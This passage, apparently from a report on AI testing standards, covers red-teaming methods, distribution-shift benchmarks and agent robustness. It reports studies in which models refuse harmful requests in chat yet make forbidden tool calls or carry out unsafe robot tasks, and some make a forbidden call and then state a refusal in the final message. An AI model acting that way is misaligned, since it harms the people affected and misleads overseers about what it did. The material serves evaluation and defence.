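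Repeatability has limits even for software. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 34% of scenarios when the strongest attacker had a fixed set of strategies. It resisted in only 5% when the attacker started with none but recorded what worked as it went. A standard would have to specify whether the attacker may learn from one scenario to the next and which model runs the attacker. The standards body would also have to replace that model regularly. Many researchers withhold their attack software for fear of misuse, so the body may need to keep its own copy and run the tests itself.

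A contracted team can invent attacks that no program would try, and the standard can set the team's hours in advance. Suppose a team has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour, and half of such teams would succeed within seven hours. The chance of finding nothing in $H$ hours is then $2^{-H/7}$, which is 45% for an eight-hour day and 2% for a 40-hour week. The system would pass a one-day test nearly half the time, so we would set the time limit at several times the hours that comparable systems have withstood. At an assumed \$200 an hour, 40 hours would cost \$8,000. Another team might get a different result, and the same team will probably be faster next year, so the report should describe the team's experience, tools and knowledge of the defence along with its hours.

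Open competitions have produced the strongest results so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. Participants collectively succeeded on all of these, while the search succeeded on 69%. Much of the participants' success came from how many of them there were, since the best individual who tried every scenario succeeded on 75%. Prizes came to \$20,000 there and \$40,000 in the later contest, not including the costs of staff, software and running the models. But a competition takes weeks, and nobody can repeat it exactly. In the 2025 challenge, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and warned that this may have inflated the attack success rate measured against it. Participants also choose where to focus their effort. Inviting the public to compete on requests about biological weapons would be reckless.

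| | Automated attacker | Contracted team | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Good, if the attacker and target stay fixed | Moderate, depends on the people | Poor |
| Cost | Mostly computing, low per extra test | Fees for every test | Prizes, staff and several weeks |
| Strength | Moderate, rises with the model that runs it | High | Highest so far, if many people take part |

For most products, it is sensible to run an automated attacker on every release and hire a team to attack the system before a major launch or a change of safeguards. Agents that handle money or private records could also enter a periodic competition, and the new attacks found there would help to update the automated attacker. The hospital with the triage assistant would struggle to organise all this, but its vendor could do it with mock letters and records. Each report should give the number of attempts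 or hours, what feedback the attacker received, and the share of ordinary tasks the system still completed. People should check a sample of the attacks recorded as successful.

Adaptive testing requires access to the system. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Testers also need access after the developer repairs the system. AISI could not verify how effective GPT-5.5's final safeguards were, because of a configuration problem in the deployed version. A standard should require the developer to give testers a working copy of the repaired system, and no system should pass until testers have attacked it again.

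## Testing image, medical and field models on shifted data

Tests for distribution shift need correctly labeled data from the changed conditions, but they don't need a search for the worst input. Such data are often hard to get. Researchers have altered existing pictures with software, collected new ones, and split records from real use so that some hospitals, cameras or years appear only in the test.

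### Kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs $x$ and answers $y$ can be written as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes which inputs turn up and $P(y\mid x)$ describes which answer is right for each. In a *covariate shift*, only $P(x)$ changes. For example, fog alters a photograph of a truck, but the right answer is still "truck". In a *concept shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, as when a hospital decides to count all chest pain as urgent.

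In a *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose a tumour detector is right on 95% of tissue samples with a tumour and on 95% of those without. If half of all samples contain a tumour, 95% of the detector's alarms are correct. In a screening programme where one sample in 100 contains a tumour, only 16% of its alarms are correct. The detector's accuracy is 95% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change. *Spawrious* (2023) notes a label shift between African and non-African regions in FMoW, a set of satellite images.

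Koh and colleagues sort shifts by *domain*, meaning the hospital, camera or region that the data come from. They treat all the data as a mixture,

$$P=\sum_{d} q_d P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution in domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. In a *subpopulation shift*, the training and test data come from the same domains in different shares. FMoW, for instance, has far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas, and a model may have to serve both equally well. In a shift to a *new domain*, the test domains had no share in the training data, as when a hospital buys a model that learned from other hospitals' slides.

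For subpopulation shifts, the usual score is accuracy in the worst domain. A model's average accuracy is a weighted mean of its accuracies in each domain, so it cannot fall below the worst of them, however the domains' shares change. This lower bound does not apply to a new domain, because nobody has yet measured the model's accuracy there.

### Corrupting photographs with software

Most image tests start from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test sets and 3.75 million pictures.

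Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of the 2012 network AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of a model's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. Suppose AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% of pictures wrong at the five severities of frost, and a newer model gets 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90% wrong. The sums are 395 and 325, so the newer model's corruption error for frost is 325/395, or 82%. ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. The rounded values average 76.9%, compared with a published mCE of 76.7%.

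An mCE of 76.7% means that ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. On clean pictures it makes little more than half as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. If the newer model in the frost example has ResNet-50's clean error, the result is

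$$\frac{325-5\times 23.9}{395-5\times 43.5}=\frac{205.5}{177.5}\approx 116\%.$$

The newer model makes fewer errors than AlexNet on images with frost, but frost raises its error rate by more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, nearly all the improvement on corrupted images came from better general accuracy, and robustness by the relative measure had, if anything, declined.

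### Collecting new or unusual photographs

Software can't imitate every way photographs differ, so ImageNetV2 uses new pictures, collected by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's original test set. People do about equally well on the old and new pictures, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that all 78 ordinary models in the study did worse on the new ones. ObjectNet differs more from the original, showing everyday objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of things from 200 ImageNet classes.

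ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so networks up to that level score close to chance. Networks that do better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet gain at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each further point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. When Swag, a common-sense test filtered in the same way, was published, the best model scored 59%. Two months later, a new model reached 86%. A test built from one model's failures mostly measures how much other models differ from it, so it is a poor choice for a lasting standard.

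The shifted test sets for ImageNet measure different things. According to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), models' accuracy on ImageNet correlates at 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 with their accuracy on renditions, sketches or ImageNet-A. Models therefore rank almost the same on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, though their accuracy is lower on ImageNetV2.

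### WILDS and shifts from real use

Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS from ten datasets that experts in each field had collected for their own purposes. In the table, the first score is for comparable conditions without the shift, and the second is for the shifted test. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
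| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in a tissue sample | New hospital | Accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's test results | New molecular structures | Average precision, % | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | New countries | Accuracy, % | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy, % | 92.2 | 56.0 |
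| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | Accuracy, % | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | New countries, worse of town and country | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's stars | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Accuracy, % | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | New code repositories | Accuracy, % | 75.4 | 67.9 |

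The training and test data come from different domains. iWildCam has 323 cameras, and none of them has pictures in both sets. FMoW's training images are satellite images from before 2013, and its test images are from 2016 onwards. Developers may tune their models on a third, separate group of domains, such as FMoW's images from 2013 to 2015, so they never tune on the test data.

Average accuracy can hide very poor performance on one group. The CivilComments model classifies 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in its worst group, with groups defined by the demographic a comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic. In an example from FMoW, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. For tumour slides and camera traps, Koh and colleagues compare familiar hospitals and cameras with new ones instead of reporting a worst group. Tumour detection accuracy drops from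 93.2% to 70.3%. The camera-trap score falls from 47.0 to 31.0, measured by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights all species equally, however rare.

A model may score lower on shifted data because the new cases are harder, rather than because of the shift. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow densely, for example, so a model might do badly in those regions even after training on local pictures. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model on pictures from both the old and the new regions and tested both models in the new ones. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, and the difference of 13.7 points is due to the missing training data. Other sectors can use the same comparison to find out whether more data would help, if they can spare some labelled cases from the new sites for training.

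Training methods designed to resist shifts mostly failed on WILDS. One that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised the CivilComments score from 56.0% to 70.0%, but none of the three methods tested clearly beat ordinary training on any dataset with new domains. Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts caused no large drop, including some of driving scenes and restaurant reviews. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do. Its scores come from 2021 models, and no comparable results for 2026 models appear to have replaced them.

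### Effective robustness

A model can do well on shifted data because it is robust, or just because it is good at the task. Taori and colleagues tried to separate the two in a study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the ordinary test, using only models without special robustness training or extra data. *Effective robustness* is what a model achieves beyond that prediction:

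$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ord}}(f)\big).$$

The curve is a straight line on a log-odds scale, where a step from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51%. Suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer for ordinary models. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the curve predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the curve predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. In an example from Taori and colleagues, two models with these ordinary accuracies score 75% and 76% on the shifted data. Under the assumed curve, the first has an effective robustness of $75-66.7=8.3$ points and the second of $76-81.8=-5.8$ points, although the second has the higher accuracy on both tests.

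A method can improve effective robustness and still lower a model's accuracy on shifted data. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network without the defence. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy *relative robustness* and say a useful method should have positive values for both measures.

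By these measures, few methods helped with natural shifts. Only training on larger and more diverse data improved results on several of them, and it didn't do so reliably. The most accurate model in the study, which was trained on an additional 300 million images, reached 88.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary model of that accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and this one lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same extra images had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

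Robustness to synthetic corruptions predicted little about robustness to new photographs. Among models with robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was $-0.05$. One ResNet-50 trained on noise, blur, contrast and compression classified 51.8% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 42.1% for a baseline ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.05 points and its ordinary accuracy was more than three points below the baseline's. The correlation with corruptions was higher, about 0.6, for still frames from ImageNet videos. A corruption test can therefore be worth running for a camera that will be used in fog, but a supplier can't offer it as evidence that a model will work in a new hospital.

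### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on ordinary models following a predictable curve, and on many datasets they do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. On a suitably stretched scale, the points often formed a nearly straight line. Its $R^2$, the share of variation the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for FMoW. Changing the type of model, its settings, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

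A toy problem in the same paper suggests why. Two classes form round clouds of points, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A classifier that separates them with a flat boundary, whose direction is given by weights $\theta$, has an accuracy of $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$. Now let the shift shrink the centre to $\alpha\mu$, push it a distance $\kappa$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. The new accuracy is

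$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu+\kappa\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes. What remains is a straight line for every such classifier:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ord}}).$$

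With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%. The argument holds only if the shift does not depend on the classifier. If someone who knows $\theta$ chooses $\Delta$, the term no longer vanishes and the linear relationship can fail. This is one reason ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack.

The line also fits poorly for some shifts without an attacker, including the medical one. Models with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A hospital that chose among these models by their ordinary test scores could end up with a useless one. On small photographs with added random noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller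 and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs. For camera traps, $R^2$ was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

Later papers question how much the line proves, even where it appears. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that it is often an effect of pooling different kinds of test example. In a made-up case, model B is better than model A on ordinary data, and both are tested on 1,000 shifted images. On 900 of the images B gets 82% right and A gets 70%, but on the other 100 B gets 30% and A gets 60%. B still leads overall by 76.8% to 69.0%, so the plot would not show the reversal. The team wrote a program that searches for such subsets and found them in widely used benchmarks. Searching through enough subsets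 will always turn up some reversals by luck, so it matters that the examples in theirs had something recognisable in common.

The line may also depend on which shifts a benchmark contains. A *spurious correlation* is a shortcut that works in the training data and fails elsewhere, such as recognising one hospital's tissue stain instead of the tumour. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks where ordinary and shifted accuracy closely follow a line leave out the shifts that would make such shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. We would therefore treat the line as a pattern in particular datasets,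 which helps in interpreting the results of a shifted test but can't replace the test.

### What large pretrained models changed

Most of these benchmarks date from when researchers trained networks on ImageNet alone, so testers knew that a network had never seen blurred or foggy versions of the images. Large current models are trained on images collected from across the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found images much like those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on blurred images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Scores among recent models have also levelled off.

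Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions chosen to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion again has five intensities, but the test uses only 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people can take it too. A large model pretrained on web images got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right. It averaged 57% over the six distortions, with 88% for a checkerboard of light and dark squares and 25% for stickers. After training on the same distortions, it averaged 88%, so the distorted pictures still hold enough information to recognise most of the objects. A developer can therefore gain about 30 points by training on the test conditions, without making the model any better at handling unexpected inputs.

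Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. The best models roughly equalled the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, and did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards. People had been well ahead in studies a few years earlier. Models and people still tended to fail on different pictures, so a person checking a model's answers can't assume that an easy-looking picture was easy for the model. The newest models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and models from late 2026 may well score higher.

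Adapting a pretrained model can undo some of its advantage in robustness. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 without further training. These networks lost less accuracy on a re-collected test set than the usual line predicts. Further training on CIFAR-10 made such networks more accurate on both tests, but their loss of accuracy then matched the line's prediction. On camera-trap images, some of the advantage remained after further training. A vendor who adapts a general model for a hospital should therefore test the adapted version, since the original's robustness may not carry over.

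### Estimating accuracy without labels

Shifted data are often plentiful but come with few labels. A new hospital, for example, has thousands of slides on its first day, but pathologists need months to label them. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, compares ten algorithms that try to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data alone. It covers 29 shifted datasets, including six from WILDS, and supplies 1,444 trained models so that researchers can test the algorithms on the same ones.

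One algorithm predicts accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model gets 90% of labelled validation cases right, the algorithm finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 78% of the new hospital's cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy there is 78%. This method fails when the model is confidently wrong. Another algorithm comes from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree does too. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a tester can fit that line and use it to estimate accuracy.

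Yu and colleagues score an algorithm by how well it ranks models, with 1 for a perfect ranking, and call it effective on a dataset if it scores above 0.7. Nine of the ten algorithms were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but most failed on natural shifts. The 14 datasets with the highest average scores include none of the WILDS datasets and none of the three subpopulation shift datasets. The agreement method was the most reliable on the easier datasets, scoring at least 0.74 on each of the 13 with the highest averages.

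A method can rank models correctly and still misestimate their accuracy. If it overestimated every model by 20 points, the ranking would still be perfect, but a hospital could approve all of the models by mistake. *ALSA* (2025) proposes a method that estimates accuracy itself and reports an average error below 10 points on every dataset tested, which no competing method achieved. With a 10-point error, a model estimated at 92% could have a true accuracy of 82%. A hospital can use such estimates as a warning that something has changed, but they are not precise enough to decide whether a model passes.

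### What a standard can adopt and what a sector must collect

A common standard could adopt corruption software more easily than a fixed set of corrupted pictures. It would specify the corruptions and severities, and each sector would apply the relevant ones to its own images, such as scanner noise and bad focus for tissue slides or snow for camera traps. The standard should also include unfamiliar distortions like those in LAION-C and replace them regularly, because developers will train on any that become known.

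A standard should adopt the evaluation rules from WILDS but not its datasets. These rules require developers to keep whole hospitals, cameras or years out of training, tune on a separate group of domains, and publish accuracy on ordinary data, on shifted data and for the worst group together. Developers should also report results from several training runs where they can. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between otherwise identical runs, so one lucky run could be mistaken for a better method.

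Effective robustness is less suitable as a pass mark. Fitting the curve requires testing dozens of ordinary models, which a hospital comparing three products can't do. A mediocre model can also score well by losing less accuracy than predicted and still miss tumours, so a buyer should go by accuracy on the shifted data. Research groups and public laboratories can use effective robustness to find out which training methods work.

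No general suite can supply a sector's own test cases. For tumour detection, these would be labelled slides from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the scanner, stain and patient's group recorded for each slide. The number of hospitals matters more than the number of slides. Camelyon17's shifted test has 85,054 tissue samples, but they all come from one hospital, so the test measures accuracy there very precisely and provides little evidence about accuracy at other hospitals.

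Each group also needs enough cases. If a model's true accuracy in a group is about 80%, a test needs roughly 250 independent cases to measure it to within five percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that when the validation data held only two examples of a minority group, an extensive search over settings could select a model that got both right by chance. A model that guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 such models almost certainly will. Validation scores were also well above final test scores. A sector should therefore collect two sets of minority cases, one for developers to tune on and one that they never see.

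## Testing language models and agents under changed conditions

Testing a model on unfamiliar data requires knowing what it was trained on. WILDS controls this by keeping data from whole hospitals and cameras out of training. Outsiders can't do the same with a commercial language model, because its training data cover much of the internet and its developer usually keeps the details secret. They therefore can't tell whether a particular exam question, web page or referral letter is new to the model.

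Testers therefore mostly compare a model's answers on the original and changed versions of the same case. They change something that should not affect the correct answer, or that affects it in a known way, and check whether the model still gets it right. If it doesn't, they have found a weakness, whatever the training data contained, but a pass is harder to interpret because the training data may have included both versions.

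### Substitutes for unseen data

The table applies the usual substitutes to the hospital's triage assistant.

| Substitute | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data newer than the model | Visits from after its training data end | New cases may closely resemble old ones |
| Rewording | "Chest pain since breakfast" becomes "my chest has hurt all morning" | The meaning may change slightly |
| Changed numbers or order | A temperature of 38.2 becomes 39.6, or the symptoms come in reverse order | The right answer may change too |
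| Another language | The same complaint in Yoruba | Translation errors can look like the model's errors |
| Longer context | The same complaint after 200 pages of old records | The added pages may contain relevant facts |
| Altered tools or websites | The record system renames a field or times out | The change may make the task impossible |

Testing a model on data newer than its training data can rule out memorised answers. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) tested two models whose training data ended in October 2023 on a mathematics exam that appeared online in May 2024. But a new exam usually resembles those of earlier years, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of question. The exam also stops being new once a developer trains a model on later data, and an agent with web access could look up the answers.

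### Average accuracy and all-versions accuracy

Suppose a tester writes 100 triage cases in four wordings each, and assistants A and B both get 380 of the 400 versions right, an average accuracy of 95%. If A's 20 errors fall on 20 different cases, A gets every wording right in only 80 cases, whereas B gets every wording right in 95 if its errors are all four wordings of the same five cases. In general, with $k$ versions of each case and an average error rate of $e$, the share of cases with every version right lies between $1-ke$ and $1-e$. If errors are independent and equally likely on every version, it is $(1-e)^k$, which here is $0.95^4$, or 81%.

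A and B would assign the right level to the same number of patients if each patient used one of the four wordings at random. But staff can learn which five complaints B gets wrong and send patients with those complaints straight to a nurse. They can't do this for A, because its errors depend on how the patient phrases the complaint.

A test can also measure consistency without measuring correctness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a thesis mainly about attacks, defines a measure of robustness as the probability that a system's decision stays the same under small changes to its input. It proves that, under its assumptions, vulnerability to attacks limited to such changes is at most one minus this probability. Stable answers can still be wrong, so a triage suite should count a case as passed only if the system answers every version correctly.

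### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) scores models in this stricter way on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout but require the same skill. Such variants are hard to write well, and an audit discarded 115 of 251 candidate families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that altered the task.

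Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model is right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, drawn at random, are all right is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. This is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five and 7% for four. A family's score is the product over its four questions:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One wrong answer out of the 24 in a family therefore cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%. The table gives average scores in per cent for six of the models.

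| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

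If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent and equally likely on every try, it would get all 16 answers right $0.956^{16}$, or 49%, of the time. Its actual score is 80.5%, mainly because it tends to fail the same question repeatedly. It gets all four tries at a question right 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% if the tries were independent. Failures on different questions in a family are much closer to independent, since full independence between questions would give a score of $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, about three points below the actual one. A tester with 16 runs per case will therefore usually find more weaknesses by writing extra variants than by repeating the same one.

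Some variants were too hard for nearly every model. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. Errors in reading images accounted for 73%, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

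These scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while the questions were being written. The scores also don't show that the best models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked people to answer all four versions of each question four times each. On the original questions, individual people working without calculators were correct 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try accuracy of the top five models.

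### Agents with faulty tools and reworded tasks

Agents can fail in more ways because they also depend on tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of robustness: to attacks, infrastructure failures, changes in the operating environment and changes in the instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves out attacks and tests the other three on 15 models, the newest from mid-2026.

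They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier team had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted every task five times unchanged. It also worked from five paraphrases of the instructions, with tool faults injected at a rate of 20%, and with altered names and data formats in the tools. The robustness score for each kind of change is

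$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before it}},\,1\right).$$

Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and altered tools, but their scores for reworded instructions varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than a paraphrase. One possible reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, so the agent can try again, but the agent gets no such signal when it misreads an instruction. The alterations may also have been too mild, since Rabanser and colleagues note that these alterations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

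The ratio can hide large changes in behaviour. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks before a change and a different set of 60 afterwards has a perfect score of 1. A report should also state how many tasks went from success to failure, and compare that number with how many do so between two runs under the original conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how much an agent's results vary between runs when nothing is changed. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a weak agent can look consistent. No model was highly consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Over 24 months of model releases, a combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all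 on GAIA. The τ-bench result is based on only 26 tasks, however, so each task counts for almost four percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use software that generates test conditions, with settings for renamed fields, reordered responses and the rate of faults. This software would vary the conditions an agent faces, much as corruption software alters photographs. A standard could fix the range of each setting, and the hospital could apply the settings to a copy of its own record system.

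### Refusals that hold in chat but not in action

Most safety training and testing takes place in chat, so giving a model tools is itself a change of conditions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured its effect on five open-weight models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in sets of three, which present a similar request in plain chat, to an assistant with tools, and to an assistant with tools under added pressure. Software checks each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data without authorisation. The main score counts only harmful requests that the model refused in chat:

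$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

Without added pressure, $\Delta$ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R 7B's figure was low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Explicit safety instructions reduced $\Delta$ from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

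The prompts for assistants with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Testers who use this measure should also send each chat request several times, since a model that refuses only some of the time will respond differently to the same request in different chats.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models from several developers in 17,420 runs. Half of their prompts described a goal without naming any tool. All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in the final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. A tester who read only the final messages would have recorded these runs as refusals.

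Robots are a more extreme case. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on a real robot. Lack of information can't fully explain the difference. When the models were given a list of objects and told in text that they controlled a robot, they refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated robot, they never refused it.

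Four of the five tasks sound harmless, and the model has to work out the danger. In 174 real trials in which a model went along with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. Some of these failures therefore happened because the model didn't foresee the consequences, which more refusal training might not fix. The study used only one wording for each task.

Measurements of models' internal signals suggest part of the cause. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the signals that separate harmful from harmless requests become less distinct when the same requests are given in an agent's format. Gupta and colleagues found that a weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models they tested. Restoring the signal prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

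### Refusals in other languages

Government AI safety institutes and partner bodies from several countries tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people checked the automated judge's verdicts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues warn that literal translation is not enough. For example, an English name left in a Telugu prompt makes it a mixed-language prompt.

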